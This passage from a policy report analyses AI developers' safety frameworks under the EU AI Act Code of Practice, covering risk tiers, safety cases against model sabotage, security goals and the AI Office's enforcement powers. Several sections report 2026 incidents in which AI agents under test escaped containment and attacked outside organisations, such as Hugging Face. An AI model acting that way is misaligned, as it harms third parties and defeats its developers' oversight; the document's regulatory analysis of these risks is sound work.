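METR's template specifies when safeguards must be ready. For the cyber tier, the developer must have strong protection against theft before it builds the model. Before outsiders can use the model, the developer must also check the identity of users who want advanced cyber capabilities, monitor for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. The CBRN tier also requires that thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards fail to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats them in all cases. A commitment to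 "apply enhanced safeguards" would be much weaker, since almost any change could satisfy it.

Safeguards that must be ready before development are especially important for loss of control, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. For its AI research tier, the template requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model will not sabotage the company or trigger an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities. A governance board and an outside organisation must both approve the safety case before the company uses the model internally.

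For each risk that has tiers, the framework must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, along with the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies.

A forecast that gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching the next tier by June and a 90 per cent chance by the following March would be more useful to a security team than "We do not expect to reach the next tier soon", which is too vague to plan around. The developer could also check its forecasts at the next annual assessment. If models had repeatedly reached tiers earlier than predicted, that would be a reason to begin work on safeguards sooner.

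### Who might steal the model

A model's weights are the numerical values it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a framework with excellent safeguards against misuse may offer little protection if its security measures are poor.

Measure 6.1 requires a Security Goal, which names the attackers the developer's security must withstand. The goal must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models, and it must include insiders, outside groups that do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. According to the glossary, the outside groups have resources roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, as well as major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.

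That definition gives reviewers a minimum to test against. A promise of "industry-leading security" does not identify an attacker, so nobody can tell whether the company has kept it. METR's template adopts Security Level 3 from a scale developed by the research institute RAND. METR describes this level as preventing theft by "most malicious attackers". A developer of a leading model should probably also name foreign intelligence services as expected attackers, at least for its higher tiers. Otherwise, it would have to explain why a state would not want to steal its models.

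A developer may introduce the security measures in stages as a model's capabilities increase. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than at least one other model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### "State of the art" as a moving standard

The framework must stay at least "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. A framework can therefore become inadequate even if neither its text nor the developer's models change. For example, if researchers publish a much better method for drawing out hidden capabilities, the framework of a developer that keeps using the old method may no longer meet this standard.

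The Code's recitals allow a more workable reading of the standard than the literal one, which would require every signatory to be ahead of the industry. Under this reading, effort should be proportionate to the risk, and a company that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should get credit for it. Signatories that rely on a particular method must also keep track of their reasons for choosing it. In practice, a developer could meet the standard by listing the leading methods for each task, explaining its choice and setting a date to review it, but not just by calling its framework "state-of-the-art".

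To apply this standard, a reviewer first has to know what other companies do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares leading developers' commitments and practices with the measures in the Code's third draft. Such a survey shows which practices are already common, but it needs frequent updating and cannot by itself identify which are at the forefront.

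### What happens when a model reaches the top tier?

OpenAI's rules on cyber offence are a good test of the requirement that a framework include a tier not yet reached. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A few weeks earlier, the company had outlined how its safety and security work aligned with the Code, as Daws reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026).

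The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two capability levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counted as Critical if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. These definitions describe capabilities, as the Code requires. It is less clear whether they are measurable, because OpenAI would have to specify which test results would satisfy terms such as "many" and "well-defended".

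Critical could serve as the tier not yet reached only until Astra reached it. Unless OpenAI has added a higher tier since April 2025, either publicly or in the version it gives the AI Office, its framework has a gap under Measure 4.1. OpenAI cannot use a different kind of criterion instead, because cyber offence is one of the four specified risks.

The gap would affect more than one element of the framework. OpenAI must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached, and it cannot do so meaningfully if no higher tier exists. It would also have no safeguards planned for a model much more capable than Astra, because both would fall into the same open-ended category. METR reads the rule the same way. A note on the template's CBRN tier says that a company whose models have already reached it must define a second one.

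To close the gap, OpenAI would have to:

1. define a measurable cyber tier above Critical that Astra had not reached;
2. describe the safeguards that a model in that tier would need;
3. estimate when it would have such a model, and give its assumptions;
4. explain how the new tier would affect its decisions about whether risks were acceptable;
5. confirm the updated framework and give it to the AI Office.

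For example, the new tier might cover a model that can keep control of a large, actively defended network for weeks without detection. OpenAI could measure this in simulations against professional defenders and decide in advance to run such a model only in isolated facilities. The Code would allow many other definitions, but a tier defined only as "more dangerous than Critical" would not meet the requirement.

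Signatories must use risk tiers to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before placing it on the market, so OpenAI should have had the new tier ready before releasing Astra in the EU. OpenAI could object that Critical already triggers its strictest safeguards, so another label would not make anyone safer. This objection has some force if those safeguards are as strict as they can be, but it assumes that measures suited to Astra will also suit every later model. The requirement for a further tier is meant to make developers examine that assumption.

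A developer may release a model that reaches the highest tier if its safeguards make the risk acceptable. The missing tier would be a defect in OpenAI's planning, but it would not show that Astra's present risks were unacceptable.

### Proceeding only if the risk is acceptable

Signatories use the tiers, margins and safeguards to decide whether to proceed with a model under Measure 4.2. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, it must take measures to make them acceptable before it proceeds. These measures include adding safeguards, reassessing the risks and, as necessary, restricting, withholding, withdrawing or recalling the model.

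A good framework specifies who decides whether to pause, what evidence they need and what happens if they disagree. It also has to cover development and internal use, because a company that checks a model only just before release may already have been running a dangerous one for months. A commitment to "consider" pausing would not satisfy Measure 4.2.

Measure 4.2 has no exception for competitors' actions, but several developers' public frameworks have contained one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

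Google DeepMind presented the safeguards in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google has since revised the framework, so the wording may have changed. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

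The companies argue that stopping alone may achieve little. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Google DeepMind argued that safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers have them. If three companies have equally dangerous models and only one protects its weights well, an attacker can steal from the other two.

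Critics reply that such clauses can start a race to the bottom, in which every company cites another's conduct to justify its own. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, in the German trade publication Digital Magazin, makes this point but accepts that a company can hardly maintain stricter standards alone without losing market share. It adds that outsiders cannot easily establish whether a competitor's model is less safe or just marketed differently.

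The companies' argument is stronger for weapons risks than for loss of control. If a freely available model already gives would-be attackers the help they need to make a weapon, a second model with the same knowledge may add little danger. But every additional model that might escape oversight is a separate source of risk, whatever competitors have done. The argument is also weaker within the EU, where competitors that offer models with systemic risk have their own duties under Article 55, whether or not they have signed the Code.

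These "marginal-risk" clauses concern cases where a developer considers going further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin reports that the Office also expects strict evidence and procedures, though it had not yet presented a final method for judging them.

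The Office's position implies that it does not regard every such clause as a breach. This is consistent with Measure 4.2 if the clause helps determine whether a risk is acceptable. For example, a developer might show that releasing its model would add very little risk because equivalent capabilities were already widely available. Similar reasoning appears in the Code, which exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is free to download. A clause that let the developer proceed after finding the risk unacceptable would be much harder to defend, because Measure 4.2 rules this out.

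Anthropic's reported change could therefore conflict with the Code only if the company has no significant lead and no available safeguard makes the risk acceptable. As a signatory, it would then have to stop, even if its public policy allowed it to continue. Otherwise, it could comply by adding safeguards or limiting the release, and the clause on pausing would not matter.

### Who is responsible inside the company?

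A framework must describe who is responsible for systemic risk, because even a clear rule about stopping will fail if nobody has the authority to apply it. Commitment 8 divides the work into four responsibilities. The Code presumes that a developer has met Measure 8.1 if it follows a model arrangement, as appropriate for its risks:

| Responsibility | The task | Who has it in the model arrangement |
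|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory body, such as a risk committee, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, with duties passed down to operational managers |
| Support and monitoring | Help and check the owners, and conduct risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer |
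| Assurance | Tell the supervisory body whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

Ownership belongs with the heads of research and product because they make the daily decisions that create risk, and a safety team without power over those decisions could not manage it. These heads also have the strongest interest in a release, so the other three roles exist to check them. A framework that assigned everything to "our safety team" would remove the separation between the owners and the people who check them. A better one would name the posts, state who can halt a release, and explain what the monitoring executive can do if the owners disagree.

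Measure 8.2 requires that these people also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because evaluators who cannot run a model extensively may underestimate what it can do. Measure 8.3 requires developers to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's suggested signs of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against those who give the authorities information about risks.

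The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, released by the EU Publications Office on 28 October 2026, examines this commitment. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the three measures, compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and recommends priorities for implementing each. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist only for that measure. A developer could therefore use the checklist to examine its division of responsibilities, but not its tiers, forecasts or safety margins.

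The catalogue entry names no individual authors. It lists the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office, as the corporate author. This links the study closely to the regulator but does not make it a Commission decision or formal guidance, and its abstract presents the recommendations as the answer to a research question. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with guidance from the AI Office, but unless the Office adopts the study as guidance, a developer can treat the checklist as informed advice and depart from it for good reasons.

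### The public version may not be the whole framework

Most outside criticism of frameworks relies on published versions, which can differ from the full text that companies give the AI Office. A published summary may leave out anything whose disclosure would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, which could easily include forecasts of unreleased models or security details. A company need not publish a summary at all if all its models qualify under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, an established reference model.

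The two documents may not have the same scope. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, but the Code requires tiers for harmful manipulation. If OpenAI submitted only that version, it left out a mandatory risk. But it could have covered manipulation in a supplement or a separate EU framework, and it could have added a cyber tier above Critical or a stricter rule on pausing in the same way.

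If a published framework is missing an element, an outsider has good reason to ask the company about it, but cannot conclude that the filed version lacks it too. Conflicting statements are harder to explain than omissions. If a company publicly reserves the right to proceed when a competitor does, but has promised the AI Office that it will proceed only if the risk is acceptable, its staff need to know which rule applies.

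## What can the AI Office do to review frameworks, and what has it said and done?

Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks, including parts the public cannot see. Articles 89 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act give it several powers to act on what it reads. Most of these powers formally belong to the European Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office. None of these articles mentions frameworks, so the AI Office can use the powers to address a framework only indirectly.

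### Monitoring, complaints and alerts

Article 89(1) lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to codes of practice. It can do this without a complaint or suspicion. As part of this monitoring, it can compare a framework with the Code to find gaps such as a missing risk tier, a forecast without dates, or a clause that lets the company proceed after finding a risk unacceptable, but it cannot tell from the text whether the company follows its framework. The AI Office is probably the only body that receives every signatory's full text, so it can see which signatories' safeguards are weaker than the rest.

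The AI Office has opened an anonymous whistleblower tool for people professionally connected to model providers, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. An engineer who knew that a team had skipped a promised evaluation could report it there and answer follow-up questions without giving their name. Under Article 89(2), downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on someone else's model) can also complain that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. They are more likely to notice missing technical documentation than a weak framework, which they would rarely see in full.

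The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the obligations of model providers. A researcher or campaign group that finds a serious flaw in a published framework therefore seems to have no formal way to complain about it, though they can still write to the AI Office.

Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of members must approve the alert, which has to include the relevant facts and a justification. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or request corrective measures. An alert has to be about a model, so the panel could not use one just to object to a badly written framework. But it could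 cite the framework's weaknesses as a reason to think that the developer had underestimated a model's risks.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). Article 55 does not require a framework assessment, so the Commission would probably have to request one as additional information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and specify what information the Commission wants (summary in European Commission, *Article 91*).

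This is the most useful power for checking adherence, since most of the evidence is in the company's internal records. The AI Office could ask for:

- the latest framework assessment, or the notes behind it if the company never wrote it up;
- the list of occasions on which the company did not follow its framework, with the reasons;
- the test results that led it to place a model below a particular risk tier;
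- the record of who approved the last change to the framework, and on what evidence.

A provider could answer all this truthfully and still reveal little, for example by sending a two-page summary written for the AI Office. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, but the AI Office has to know enough about the provider to notice that something is missing.

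### Testing the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It may do so if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. The full text of Article 92 is on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

An evaluation can show whether a framework produces correct answers. In the earlier example, a developer's cyber tier starts at eight-hour challenges, and its own tests put its new model at five hours. If the AI Office's testers get the same model to complete nine-hour challenges, the developer either tested it poorly or left too small a safety margin. Testers can also try to break the safeguards the framework promises for a tier. They cannot learn from the model whether managers ignored a warning, whether the forecasts are sensible or who has the authority to stop a release.

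*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and this access may match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot see which tests the evaluators run. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with that or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

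Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider under Article 92(7). The dialogue can cover internal testing, internal safeguards against systemic risks, and other "internal procedures and measures" for mitigating those risks. These subjects make up much of a framework, so Article 92(7) comes closer than any other enforcement provision to describing a framework review. But the dialogue is only for gathering information, and the AI Office does not have to reach a conclusion.

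### Orders and fines

The AI Office's power to make a company improve a framework it finds inadequate is less direct than one might expect. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request measures to comply with "Articles 53 and 54", but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but it remained after legislators amended the Act in July 2026.

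For systemic risk, the Commission would have to use the other parts of Article 93(1). It can request mitigation measures if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it would normally have to test a model before demanding better safeguards. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but that would be a drastic response to a framework that lacks a forecast or defines a tier vaguely.

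A negotiated promise may be the most practical way to change a framework. Under Article 93(3), if a provider offers during a structured dialogue to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. For instance, a provider might promise to add a higher tier for cyber risk and to have that tier's safeguards ready before training a model that could reach it. If the provider broke that promise, the Commission could reopen closed proceedings.

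Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can do so for infringements of the Act and for failures to cooperate, such as refusing access to a model. The Code is voluntary, so the Commission cannot fine a signatory just for breaking a commitment in it. It would have to show that the same conduct infringed the Act, for example by failing to assess and mitigate a systemic risk as Article 55 requires. When setting the fine, it must take into account commitments the provider has made under a code.

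Under the implementing regulation, the Commission notifies the provider of its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before proceedings begin. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must issue a decision closing the proceedings. Such a decision would establish only that the Commission had no grounds to fine the provider for the conduct in question, though the provider might present it as approval of its framework.

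### What stays confidential

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and the experts it appoints to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and frameworks contain plenty of both. The AI Office could therefore review a framework thoroughly, demand changes and get them without the public finding out.

Confidentiality has an exception when a company receives preliminary findings. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can then inspect the Commission's file, normally without redactions, on condition that they do not share the contents with the company. If the Commission used one developer's framework as evidence of what another should have done, the second developer's advisers could probably read it. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh its importance for the company's defence.

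### Developers that have not signed

The powers in Articles 91 to 93 apply to every provider of general-purpose models, so they cover Meta, a non-signatory, as fully as OpenAI, a signatory. The AI Office receives a signatory's framework automatically, but would have to ask a non-signatory for whatever that company uses instead.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus its supervision of signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. It expects other providers to explain how their own measures comply with the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures and identifying the gaps. It also warned these providers that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they work. Non-signatories avoid the duty to assess their own frameworks, but may have to answer many of the same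 questions from the AI Office.

### Who would do the work?

Published staffing figures for the AI Office are easy to misread because similar numbers refer to different groups. The figures come from Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*; Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*; and Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

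| Number | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | The evaluation unit | Stan, 28 July 2026 |
| 40 of 140 | Staff working on AI safety | Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in Agence Europe, before August 2026 |
| 38 of 145 | The AI safety team | A Commission official, in Soares, 30 July 2026 |
| 34 of 145 | The regulation and compliance team | The same official |
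| About 35 | People working on enforcement | Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, in Soares |
| 38 | Extra posts that the Commission has proposed | Soares; depends on the EU's 2027 budget |

The figures of 36, 38 and 40 probably describe the same safety team at different times or with different rounding. Touzet's figure is close to the size of the compliance team. The 38 proposed posts would be added to the current staff, and their number matches the safety team's current size only by coincidence. By the official's numbers, the two teams have 72 people in total. They would have 110 if the EU funded every new post and assigned them all to this work. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

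Whether 72 people are enough depends on the task. At most 15 or so companies have models above the Act's threshold, and a small group could read all their frameworks closely every year. Testing their models would take far more people, as well as computing power and secure facilities. In September 2026 the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on a report by the technology site Heise. The Commission has also invited tenders for technical assistance with AI safety, with one part on evaluating AI agents.

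The AI Office can draw on outside scientists through the Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, and its *AI Scientific Panel* lists their names. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Panel members Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio helped write the Code, so the AI Office can ask them what they meant by an "appropriate" assessment. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model, without a separate selection procedure.

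Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, became the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser when enforcement began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes his role as supporting model testing and evaluation. In November 2026 he was also on the Commission's list of panel members, so he appears to advise the regulator while sitting on the independent panel.

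### From goodwill to enforcement

For the first year, the AI Office relied on cooperation. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them to comply fully. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative".

The limits of this approach became clear in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model raised concerns about cyberattacks and the Commission could negotiate for access to models but not demand it. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but could not yet say whether it would get access.

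The AI Office also discussed the Code with its signatories in a Signatory Taskforce. The meeting on 27 March 2026 dealt with harmful manipulation and forecasts of risk tiers, both of which a framework must cover. On 17 July the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could help developers find risks after a model's release and supplement their pre-release evaluations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A developer may learn from such information that a safeguard works less well than it did in tests, which could be a reason to reassess the framework early.

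The AI Office also gave its position on marginal-risk clauses at the July meeting, but CADE's two accounts differ slightly on what these clauses cover. One describes a provider considering whether to advance its models' capabilities because of a competitor's unsafe release. The other describes a provider considering a change to its "safety approach". This second description is broader, since it would include weakening the protection of a model the provider already has. A developer that wanted to rely on such a clause would need to know which meaning the AI Office intended.

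On 30 July 2026, the Commission announced the start of enforcement and publicised the complaint channels and Abate's appointment. Its officials were already dealing with the incidents in which AI agents under test had attacked outside organisations. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

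### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. At least some were sent before the 29th, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them. The requests may have gone out in more than one batch, but 24 August is the best available date for the first.

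Borak reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent external evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

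The accounts agree that the Commission asked about both safety and training data, but they differ on whether all 30 companies had to answer the safety questions. Since there are at most about 15 providers of models with systemic risk, most of the 30 presumably did not receive the questions on Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Chinese companies were among them, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). None of the large Chinese developers was on the Commission's list of signatories in September, so the requests probably reached companies outside the Code.

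The title of the requests, "Simple request for information", could also mislead providers into thinking they don't have to reply. According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq does not apply that rule to general-purpose models, and warns that a provider that ignores a request under Article 91 risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover.

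The safety questions cover some of the same subjects as a framework. A company asked about security would have to explain which attackers it can withstand, and one asked about external evaluation would have to say when it brings in outsiders and what they may test. The AI Office could use the replies to check whether a company does what it promised in its framework. But none of the published descriptions mentions a question about the framework itself or about the developer's assessment of it.

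### OpenAI and Anthropic

In September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control, etailment reported. Virkkunen described the first requests to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, at a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. She said one question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

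On 14 October Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. According to the summary in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests. If that is right, the AI Office first tried cooperation, then used its legal power within about ten weeks of receiving it.

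*L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, adds that each company had received two requests and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November. These two details come only from KultureGeek, a small outlet. The Commission reportedly wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments since. A framework assessment prompted by an incident should answer the last question.

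The Commission may next open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected this to happen that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies. By then, the Commission had not publicly opened proceedings against either company or fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

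A case would test whether the Act covers a company's internal testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers who dispute the Commission's position argue that this puts testing outside the Act. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

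The exemption looks stronger for a model that a company has never released than for one that it already sells and is testing again. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. If Sol was on the EU market by then, it would be hard to argue that the whole episode concerned a model still in research.

The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, and much of a good framework deals with the period before release. If the exemption covers testing before release, a signatory would still have promised to follow those parts of its framework, but the Commission would struggle to fine it for breaking that promise. According to Arab48, Virkkunen has taken the wider view that the Act's rules cover the lifecycle of models.

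### What the AI Office has said about frameworks

As of 4 December 2026, the AI Office did not appear to have published a method or criteria for reviewing frameworks, or the results of any review. It may have given companies its views privately, for example in the taskforce or in a structured dialogue. It also seems to have made no public statement on framework assessments under Measure 1.3, such as how long they should be, who should carry them out or whether it intends to ask for them.

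The AI Office has made few known statements about what frameworks should contain. The clearest is its position on marginal-risk clauses, which became public through short summaries of a meeting. The October 2026 study on risk responsibilities goes into more detail, but the AI Office does not seem to have adopted it as guidance. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen also spoke of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. Such guidance would help settle what a framework should say about testing.

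Other inferences about how the AI Office judges frameworks are based on its general enforcement work. Its questions suggest that it cares most about containment, external evaluation and monitoring after release, so a developer would be sensible to review those parts of its framework first. This focus does not show that the AI Office is satisfied with the rest. The summer's incidents made containment urgent, so the AI Office would naturally ask about it before asking about forecasts.

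Virkkunen has made one remark that bears on when a company should stop. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that she said in October that some warnings about the dangers of AI might be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is stricter than the Code, which lets a developer release a dangerous model if its safeguards make the risk acceptable. She was speaking to the press and probably didn't mean the remark as a legal test. If companies took it as one, they would have a reason to be less frank about their models' capabilities.

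### Dialogue or early penalties?

Before enforcement began, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. In an open letter in July 2026, researchers and civil-society organisations urged Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

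The Act supports starting with dialogue, since Articles 91, 92 and 93 all provide for a structured dialogue before the Commission makes a formal demand. Dialogue suits a small office and can bring out information that a regulator would not know to ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on their incidents before telling the public, and might have been slower to do so if they had expected an immediate fine. Dialogue also suits frameworks in particular, because much of what the Code requires is a matter of judgement. It would be harsh to fine a company for misjudging an "appropriate" safety margin when the AI Office has never said what margin is appropriate.

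The signatories of the letter can reply that companies have less reason to improve if they never expect a penalty. The Mythos talks showed that access can be slow when a developer does not have to grant it, and the AI Office reportedly found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. Touzet also argued that regulators should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models, and should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred. That is a strong argument for reviewing frameworks, which are meant to deal with dangers before they cause an incident, because a regulator that acts only after incidents will mostly learn about risks that have already materialised.

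Politics makes early penalties riskier. After the EU fined Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act, US President Donald Trump said the EU was "robbing" US firms and would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. A fine for a poor framework that had caused no visible harm would be especially hard to defend in such a dispute. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, as they did under earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity.

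The two approaches conflict less over frameworks than over fines. The AI Office could formally ask every provider of a model with systemic risk for its latest framework assessment, if the provider has one, without accusing anyone of an infringement. This would take little staff time, and a company that had already done an assessment could comply quickly. The AI Office could also use the responses to publish general guidance on what a good assessment contains, without naming companies or revealing their secrets. Companies could then no longer say they did not know what the AI Office expected, and the case for penalties would be stronger.

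Touzet's three-to-six-month period ends in early February 2027. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would fall within it, but they would begin with attacks that have already happened. The Commission would examine the companies' frameworks only if it asked why their testing rules had failed to prevent those attacks.

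## What have outside assessments of the frameworks found?

The AI Office has not published a review of any framework, so the public assessments come from researchers and non-profit organisations. They work mainly from published texts, and each group has chosen its own standard. Most of the scores are low, but how well they measure adequacy depends on the standard used.

### The rubric of 2024

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to grade frameworks when only four companies had published one. They thought regulators might one day have to judge whether frameworks were adequate, and that governments and researchers should start learning how. They also hoped that public grades would make companies compete to write better ones. Their rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators:

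| Criterion | Question | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework, if followed, keep risks acceptable? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Does it account for uncertainty? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Compliance | Is the company likely to keep them? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
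| Empowerment | Can the staff responsible do the job? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Expert review, implementation audits |

Graders mark the framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The mark reflects how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A framework that gets the core right but has notable weaknesses would earn a C.

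Outside experts could apply the rubric in a survey or in a Delphi study, in which they answer a survey, discuss the results in a workshop and then revise their grades. Auditors could also apply it inside the company, with access to confidential documents and staff. Alaga and colleagues considered audits especially useful for judging credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, about which a published text gives outsiders little information.

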